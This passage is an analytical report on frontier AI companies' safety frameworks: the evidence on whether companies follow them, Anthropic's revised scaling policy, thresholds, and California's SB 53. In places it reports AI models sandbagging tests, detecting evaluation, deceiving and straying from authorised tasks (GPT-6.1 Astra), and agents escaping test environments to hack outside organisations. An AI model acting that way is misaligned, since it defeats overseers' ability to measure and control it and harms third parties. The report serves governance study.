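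The argument for variety is weaker for thresholds than for procedures. A company can tell within a few months whether a new kind of report helps its managers make decisions, but it cannot wait for a catastrophe to learn whether it set its biological threshold in the right place. Even if no catastrophe happens, the company may just have been lucky. Companies could compare more modest results, such as how often attackers defeat their safeguards, but only if they measured them in similar ways.

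These differences also make coordination harder, because some companies judge their own models partly by what others have released. Suppose one company sells a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A second company, using Meta's 2025 test, finds that its model no longer "uniquely" enables anything and releases it. A third then argues that stricter protection would achieve little, since two available models already have the same ability. Each may have followed its own framework, but the public is less safe than if all three had followed a common standard.

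OpenAI's conditions for lowering its requirements in response to a competitor are a useful restraint, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. A shared minimum standard for the worst dangers would be more reliable, and companies could still experiment with how to meet it. They would have to agree on how much help from a model is too much and how strong safeguards must be, the two points on which their frameworks are least precise.

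## Why outsiders could not tell whether the frameworks were followed or worked

Grades for the framework documents, such as SaferAI's, don't measure whether companies follow them. A company can ignore a precise framework or carefully follow a vague one. Bengio and colleagues described this problem more explicitly each time they returned to the subject.

In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues said only that most efforts to manage AI risks lacked validation. By November there were twelve frameworks, and the Second Key Update described two limitations. Many of the promised measures are voluntary, which makes them easier to adapt but leaves companies free to neglect them. Companies also lacked clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, which capabilities would exceed that level, and which mitigations to apply. The update concluded that overall effectiveness "remains uncertain" and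 that there is significant disagreement about whether current approaches are appropriate or sufficient. This conclusion covers both frameworks and technical safeguards, such as filters and refusal training, so it is not a verdict on frameworks alone.

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain. They write that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks are still limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audits exist. They add that frameworks may not ensure effective risk management on their own, because their effect depends on how well and how fully companies implement them.

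Assessment was "limited" but still possible, and the three reasons for the limits could change in different ways. The first, that the frameworks were new, will matter less over time. Seven of the twelve were only about a year old when the edition came out, so a company might have released only a few models under one. The other two will remain unless someone discloses the information and auditors get both access and an agreed procedure. Legal duties and outside reviews began to address these two gaps during 2026.

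Companies hold most of the relevant information, including what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of it private. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they offer the public, so outsiders may be unable to examine the most important models. There is also no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

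A company might promise to test a version of each model that does not refuse requests, and to hold the model back if it crosses a threshold. To check this, an outsider would need to know which version the staff tested and when, what score counted as crossing the threshold, and who made the final decision. A system card might give only the score, which would show that the company ran a test but not whether it kept its promise.

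### Evidence from earlier promises

Direct evidence about frameworks was scarce, so Bengio and colleagues relied partly on a study of older promises. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models with red teams, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their promises.

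The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, keeping the wording as close as possible to the original text. For example, they split the commitment on weights into cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. With only two possible scores, some of that agreement would happen by chance, so small differences between companies do not mean much.

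The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time had the six highest scores. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

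Companies scored best on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace their origin, averaging 92%. They scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero. In the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues summarise these results as the companies' highest and lowest levels of commitment, which is slightly too strong because both figures have problems.

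The 92% overstates what the companies did. Half of them did not develop models that produce audio or images, and the researchers gave them the points because the commitment did not apply to them. The eight companies that did develop such models averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

The 17% figure, by contrast, may understate how good companies' security is. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good security that it does not describe. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Some of the sixteen also did little model development of their own and had few weights to protect. Still, each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so companies can publish something about their security without giving attackers detailed instructions.

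According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier check by *MIT Technology Review* came to broadly similar conclusions. The magazine asked the seven original signatories directly what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Because the magazine used a different method, the uneven results are less likely to come only from the way Wang and colleagues searched for documents.

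From these findings, Bengio and colleagues conclude only that adherence to frameworks will probably vary between companies and between subjects. This conclusion is reasonable because eight of the twelve companies with frameworks were among the sixteen, the two sets of promises overlap in content, and neither carried a penalty for breaking it when the companies made it. The eight met about two-thirds of the indicators on average, well above the average for the whole group but still far from all of them.

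The study supports little beyond that. It has no evidence about the other four companies, G42, Magic, Naver and xAI, because they never made the White House commitments. It also stops at the end of 2024, before seven of the twelve companies had published a framework. Meta, Cohere and Nvidia, for instance, scored zero on securing weights but included weight security in the frameworks they published a few weeks or months later. The scores cannot show whether these companies improved their security in the meantime or put in writing what they already did.

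The White House text is three pages long and so vague in places that the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping a promise. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms. A company's own framework is usually more specific, which should make it easier to tell when the company breaks it.

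But many of the promises in a framework are conditional. A company that never finds a dangerous ability keeps its promise to pause without doing anything, just as companies without audio models kept theirs. A study of watermarks and bug bounties can hardly show whether a company would keep a promise that required giving up a major product. The precautionary safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted in 2025 are better evidence because the companies did have to act, though none had to give up a release.

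### What companies disclosed in 2025

Companies can also report on themselves through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. Organisations answer a standard set of questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses reports from 20 organisations. The organisations include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also telecommunications companies, advisory firms and educational institutions, according to a September announcement from the OECD (2025).

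Some of the answers are encouraging. The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes red-teaming, secure test environments, gradual release and board oversight. Organisations that develop highly capable models reported using capability thresholds to trigger extra safeguards. Several participants also found that writing the report improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams, a benefit that would not show up in a study of public documents.

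The reports are weak evidence of adherence because the organisations describe their own practices and the OECD does not assess whether the descriptions are correct. The reports are also hard to compare, since developers of frontier models answered the same questions as small teams working on regional language models. The most important gap, which Bengio and colleagues identify in the Key Update, is that few of the organisations disclose their full methods or systematically check whether the controls they document correspond to real-world results.

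The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) assessed seven companies from the outside, using 33 indicators and evidence gathered between March and June 2025. The evidence came mainly from the companies' own publications, along with press reports, independent research and a questionnaire. Six experts then graded each company in six areas, including safety frameworks, where Anthropic and OpenAI received a C, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI a D+. Zhipu.ai and DeepSeek, which had not published frameworks, failed in that area.

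Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological terrorism or cyberattacks. Looking for such abilities is the first thing a framework commits a company to do, and by then Meta had a published framework and xAI had a draft. Either company may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

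The grades are less useful for this purpose. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot trace a D+ back to particular evidence. The institute also campaigns for binding rules. Its president, Max Tegmark, took the results as proof that self-regulation "simply isn't working", a stronger claim than grades can support. The count of companies that reported tests is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone's weighting.

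Even when a company publishes its tests, readers may struggle to interpret them. Bengio and colleagues cite *Audit Cards* (2025), by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, for the finding that evaluation reports are hard to interpret because they leave out details. Suppose a company reports that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks. That could be reassuring if skilled testers spent weeks on it and gave the model good tools and many attempts, but it would be alarming if they had two days with a version that refused half of the requests. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the company tested the model as thoroughly as it promised.

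xAI is the clearest example of a company that did not follow its framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues describe the case in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and add that Grok 4's performance on cyber tests exceeded specific capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, no longer included those thresholds.

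In xAI's defence, the framework was still a draft in July, and the old thresholds may have been badly chosen. But even if xAI had published a model card after the release, outsiders could not have used it to question the release beforehand.

The Grok 4 case is a single example, and it came to light because a missing document is easy to notice. If a company skipped a promised test, or tested a weaker version of the model than it should have, outsiders would usually see no sign of it. They therefore cannot use the known cases to estimate how often companies break their frameworks. A company with no known breaches may be careful, or may break promises that are harder to observe.

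### Why success is hard to define

Even if outsiders knew exactly how well companies followed their frameworks, they would still need to determine whether the frameworks worked. That requires knowing what a framework should achieve, which most frameworks do not state in measurable terms.

Safety engineers in older industries often start from a numerical limit on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, while a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. If an aircraft engineer's analysis gives one such failure in a hundred million flight-hours, the design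 is not good enough, whatever safety features it has.

Bengio and colleagues note that company frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk. xAI is a partial exception. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) scored five companies on whether they state, fully in numbers, how probable and how severe a harm they would tolerate. xAI received 50% and the other four received zero. All five also received zero for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to accept. xAI still released Grok 4 without a model card, so a company can be relatively precise about its limits and careless about its other promises.

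If a company does not state how much risk it will accept, that amount can only be inferred from what it does. Suppose two companies both promise strong safeguards once a model can help a novice make a weapon. The first releases its model with safeguards that fail in one attack out of a thousand, and the second with safeguards that fail in one out of twenty. The second company accepts much more risk, but neither has broken its promise, because neither said how strong the safeguards had to be. An outsider also could not say that either framework had failed unless a catastrophe occurred.

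The link between a capability and the harm it could cause is also weak. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out a biological attack from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. If ten people attempt it each year, the model adds an average of one successful attack per century. If a thousand people attempt it each year, the model adds an average of one per year. The model's capability and test scores would be the same in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of a hundred.

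Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds often neglect such outside factors, which makes it harder for companies to justify a particular safeguard or decide how strong to make it. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute had a similar complaint about model cards, which usually lack explicit reasoning linking a test to the risk it is meant to measure. The reviewer had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous abilities in time.

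Tests can also mislead a company about its own model. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their true ability when tested. Good scores also do not guarantee good behaviour in use. In one study, models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

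When disasters are rare, a year without one provides almost no evidence that a framework works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an AI disaster is 1% without a framework and 0.5% with one that works. The probability of a year without a disaster is then 99.5% if the framework works and 99% if it has no effect. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.005, so one such year should multiply the odds that the framework works by about 1.005. Someone who began at 50% would move to about 50.1%.

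Waiting longer does not help much. Ten years without a disaster would raise the odds that the framework works by a factor of only about 1.05, and raising them by a factor of ten would take more than 450 years. A disaster would not settle the question either. It is half as likely if the framework works, so it would halve those odds, which still leaves a good chance that the framework was working and the world was unlucky. The real situation is worse, because nobody knows whether the 1% assumed in this calculation is correct.

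Common events are much more informative. If a company's new filter cuts successful jailbreaks from 100 to 50 per thousand attempts, a few thousand attempts are enough to show the improvement clearly. Near misses, attempted thefts of model weights and accounts banned for dangerous requests could provide similar evidence, although someone would still have to work out how each relates to a catastrophe. Incident reports are therefore very important for judging frameworks. Bengio and colleagues write that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to assess how much current practices reduce risk and how consistently companies apply them. Their Key Update cites the 2025 index's finding that even leading companies with frameworks often have no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents.

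### What the companies can say in reply

The simplest defence of thin frameworks is that companies may do more than they publish, which Stelling and colleagues accept. A company that makes a detailed promise risks legal claims if it falls short, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to write down less than it does. This possibility is a good reason not to assume the worst of a company with a thin framework, but it doesn't justify trusting the company without independent audits.

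Secrecy can also be legitimate. A full description of how a company protects its weights would help a thief, and a detailed account of a biological test could reveal which steps a model does well. Companies may also lack the authority to disclose what they have shared with a government. Wang and colleagues accept these points but argue that most companies could say more without harming their security or their business. They suggest, for example, that six months after making a commitment, companies publish what they have done about each part of it. An auditor bound by confidentiality could also check the sensitive details and publish only the conclusion, so security is a poor reason to withhold them from everyone outside the company.

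Participants in the Hiroshima process strongly objected to any ranking of their reports because it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part, according to the OECD. The concern is reasonable, since a company that admits one of its safeguards failed may look worse than one that never mentions its failures. Comparing companies may still be worthwhile, but to do it fairly, outsiders would have to treat silence as a gap in the evidence and give some credit for admitting problems.

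The last defence is that voluntary measures are flexible. Wang and colleagues note that such measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and choose them for reasons other than reducing their legal risk. But companies need comparable measurements to learn which ways work best, and Bengio and colleagues point out that there are few shared metrics. Flexibility also makes it easier for companies to back out of commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, by July 2026, reviewers for a later edition of the institute's index had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

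None of these replies shows that the frameworks work, but together they are a good reason not to treat the lack of evidence as evidence of failure. The 2026 International AI Safety Report accepts that frameworks can be useful under specific conditions, for risks with a credible path to harm, and stresses that they vary widely in scope, thresholds and enforceability. It also calls them "the most detailed form of voluntary organisational risk management currently in use".

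## How companies changed and applied their frameworks in 2026

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced on 24 February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's earlier promise to pause, alone if necessary, when its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

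### Anthropic's old and new text

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". The table below compares version 2.2 with the July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

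| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Use interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable models | Delay in two competitive situations; in others, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |
| Help for novices making weapons | All CBRN weapons; ASL-3 safeguards and security | Chemical and biological weapons only; protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
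| Help for expert weapon-makers | Substantial help to state programmes; ASL-4 standards, not yet defined | Replacing scarce specialists in making novel weapons; ASL-3-strength protections for more uses |
| Automated AI research | An entry-level researcher's work: ASL-3 security and a case that misalignment risks are acceptable. Dramatic acceleration: at least ASL-4 security | Replacing all research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress: security research, central logs, alignment assessments and Risk Reports |
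| Sabotage by a misaligned model | No separate threshold | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment | No threshold |
| Public reporting | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports at each deployment | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a Roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but dropped its promise to add stronger ones later. The most important of these was security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic now only recommends to the industry.

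Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the new threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Anthropic would have no duty to delay in a close race with one careless competitor, because neither condition would be met.

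The old promise also had an exception, which Williams and Freund say grew over time in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The policy's second version extended the exception to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, if its actions posed a serious risk to the world.

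Anthropic's promise was always conditional in principle. But the old policy started from strict requirements, which the company could lower if competitors were careless. The new policy starts from looser requirements, which the company tightens if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. As a check on this reasoning, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the Risk Report if comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead.

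### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says its old policy led it to build better misuse filters and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments that a danger was real, but this mostly did not happen.

In biology, Anthropic's models came to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Evidence like this can be enough for a company to add filters, as Anthropic did in 2025, but the company will struggle to convince a rival or a government to act on it.

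Anthropic also argues that politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to meet the policy's later requirements. It cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest standard for protecting model weights, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate the old policy's ASL-4 security with RAND's Level 4, so Anthropic might still have been able to meet its next requirement even if Level 5 was impossible.

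The new policy's main argument is that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument assumes that Anthropic does more good by continuing development than by stopping publicly, which is hard to test without stopping.

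Williams and Freund mention another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic was close to facing this problem on 10 February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes a similar warning from Anthropic about the same model, that the next weapons threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" to rule out.

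Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the first of these thresholds and replaced the second. Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the change before it had to make a decision about a particular model, but it rewrote the thresholds just as complying with them was about to become burdensome.

### What critics objected to

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that openly abandoning a commitment is better than quietly breaking it later. But he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

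Much of his evidence concerns how employees had described the policy. When a critic complained that the first version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since maintained that he was describing the conditions the policy set, and did not mean that Anthropic would never change them.

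This criticism can be made whether or not a pause would be wise. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but still holds the company accountable for having made the promise. The promise benefited Anthropic while it lasted by reassuring people who were uneasy about a safety-minded company building frontier models. Now that Anthropic has dropped its firmest commitment, those people have less reason to rely on the new Roadmap, whose goals the company itself calls nonbinding.

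Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Chris Painter, a director of METR, who liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which small risks build up. Bengio and colleagues had warned about this build-up in January 2025.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports, and that Anthropic will largely be evaluating itself. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level. But they think the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either fallen behind or used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added.

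The two sympathetic specialists were also less concerned about losing the pause commitment because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it reflects badly on if-then commitments in general, because even they did not expect the best-known promise of this kind to hold when keeping it required a sacrifice.

### How Anthropic kept revising the new policy

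The threshold for automated AI research now determines when most of Anthropic's remaining duties to delay apply. In version 3.0 of the company's framework, a model reached this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or progress itself. Version 3.1, in April, specified that it meant doubling the rate of progress.

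In the July version's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of such progress is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so to double the pace, a model would have to help produce an 81-fold gain in a single year. Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that automated research explained much of the doubling.

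The July version also clarifies that the overall pace of progress must rise. If a chip shortage halved the progress that human researchers could make and AI systems made up the difference, AI would be doing much of the research. Anthropic would still not treat the threshold as crossed, because it would expect a steady trend to continue. A model can also reach the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

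In April, Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, however, it narrowed access to fully unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. An outside review is required only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

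### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and in May announced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new rules in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two documents overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the new one depends on legal limits for computing power. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Outsiders checking a decision at either company now have to work out which document it falls under.

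OpenAI updated its framework to allow for arguments about competitors in April 2025, well before Anthropic rewrote its own. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about OpenAI's update and that some praised the company for publishing it at all.

The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies in its Summer 2026 index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table below shows its grades for five companies' safety frameworks alongside those from July 2025, and lists one weakness the institute identified at each company in 2026.

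| Company | July 2025 | Summer 2026 | Weakness identified in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B− | Thresholds without numbers |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | Unclear which internal body can halt deployment |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Needs a way to audit its framework |
| xAI | D+ | D | No procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision |

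The four companies whose grades rose are the same four that had weakened their pledges to pause. The most likely explanation is that reviewers gave credit for more complete documents while objecting to the weaker pledges in them. The index still urges Anthropic, which has the highest grade, to reverse the weakening of its pledge. The expert panel grew from six members to seven between the two editions, so a change of a third of a grade, such as OpenAI's, means little.

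Meta's newer framework gives more detail on how the company identifies risks and models threats, and adds provisions on loss of control, which its 2025 framework left out. The institute credits Google DeepMind with covering manipulation, misalignment and models used internally, although the company added the first two in September 2025. xAI's tests include no data on whether its models can automate AI research.

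According to the institute, even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Without clear authority, a company could set an exact threshold, report honestly that a model had crossed it, and still release the model because only the chief executive had the power to stop it.

Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would also support a pause. All three would do so only if several leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. They did not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

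### What the companies did at their thresholds

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covers help with known weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

Neither decision tested the new policy much. When a model reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic must maintain protections as strong as ASL-3, which it has applied to relevant models since May 2025. If it had decided that Mythos 5.2 crossed the higher threshold, it would have had to extend similarly strong protections to more uses and send policymakers recommendations on detecting the threat, but it could still have released the model. The nearest equivalent threshold in version 2.2, substantial help to a state weapons programme, required ASL-4 standards that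 Anthropic had not yet defined. Because reaching a threshold now has smaller consequences, Anthropic has less reason to deny that a model has reached one, but its decisions are also weaker evidence of whether it would accept a serious loss.

Anthropic showed more restraint over cyberattacks. Earlier in the year, it kept its first Mythos model from the general public. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 per run. Zhang gives Mythos as an example of a model crossing a high threshold in a company's framework, but Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks, so its managers were more cautious than the framework required.

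Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under export-control rules, citing national security.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Critical is the higher of OpenAI's cyber thresholds. The company had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days.

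"Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that Astra had reached the Critical level, but in 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent on similarly uncertain evidence. If OpenAI treated Astra the same way, its Preparedness Framework would require it to halt development until it had specified and met safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the line, in November, so any halt was short. The August announcement is good evidence that OpenAI will disclose an awkward result quickly, but weaker evidence that it will stop work at the Critical level.

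Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

The Preparedness Framework probably did not require this. Its thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In its 2025 update, OpenAI listed the closest subjects, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), as areas for further study and set no High or Critical levels for them.

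The framework could still have played an indirect part, because a model with High cyber capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that deceives its supervisors might defeat those safeguards. But the reported reason for shelving the model was that it failed to meet company standards on alignment, with no mention of a capability threshold, so the decision was most likely management's choice rather than a framework requirement. It shows that OpenAI would delay a product over safety concerns, but not that it would do so because its framework required it.

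### Whether thresholds can be compared

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so Astra's test results would not have reached one there. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They find that OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, but that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

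OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds are similar, but OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold before Google DeepMind's.

Anterola and colleagues propose translating such wording into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success causes, then compare the totals with and without AI. As an invented example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, for an expected $100 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected damage rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million.

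Another multiplier accounts for how the company releases the model. If restricting access to vetted customers cuts exposure to a tenth of what it would be with public access, the model adds only $20 million. Releasing the weights could push the multiplier above one, because anyone could then remove the safeguards. Two companies with differently worded thresholds could use this calculation to compare how much harm each would tolerate.

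Uncertainty in the data makes an agreed limit hard to apply. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the total by 1% would add $5 billion on the central estimate, $1 billion at the bottom of the range and $10 billion at the top. The model could therefore fall within or exceed an agreed limit of $3 billion, depending on which figure the companies used. The researchers present their own inputs, including the success rates and the multipliers for different kinds of release, as illustrations.

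For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a common minimum at all.

The paper was more successful on automated AI research, for which it proposes a threshold based on the observed pace of AI progress that fits all three companies' wording. But Anthropic had rewritten its definition only twelve days before the paper's date, so a common threshold would also require the companies to stop changing their definitions separately.

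## Laws and outside reviews that now check frameworks

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to judge the first legal requirements. California's SB 53 had been in force for about a month, and the European Commission could not yet enforce the EU's rules. Both sets of rules had a difficult first case that summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and hacked outside organisations.

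### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, applies mitigations, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages risks from models it uses internally.

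SB 53 mostly addresses adherence, by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. It doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be, so a company could write a weak framework, follow it and fully comply.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic both have separate documents for their legal duties, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may not be enforceable in the same way. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which could cover some promises in the voluntary policies, but it exempts statements made reasonably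 and in good faith.

When a company makes a material change to its framework, the law gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, though the justification does not have to be a good one. This requirement would have helped in 2025, when xAI and Google DeepMind loosened parts of their frameworks without explaining why.

Companies must also publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. For large developers, the report must summarise the risk assessments, their results and to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A large developer that released a model without a model card, as xAI did with Grok 4, would probably now be breaking the law. A summary may still leave out details that readers need to interpret a test.

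SB 53 prohibits companies from punishing a whistleblower who is a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

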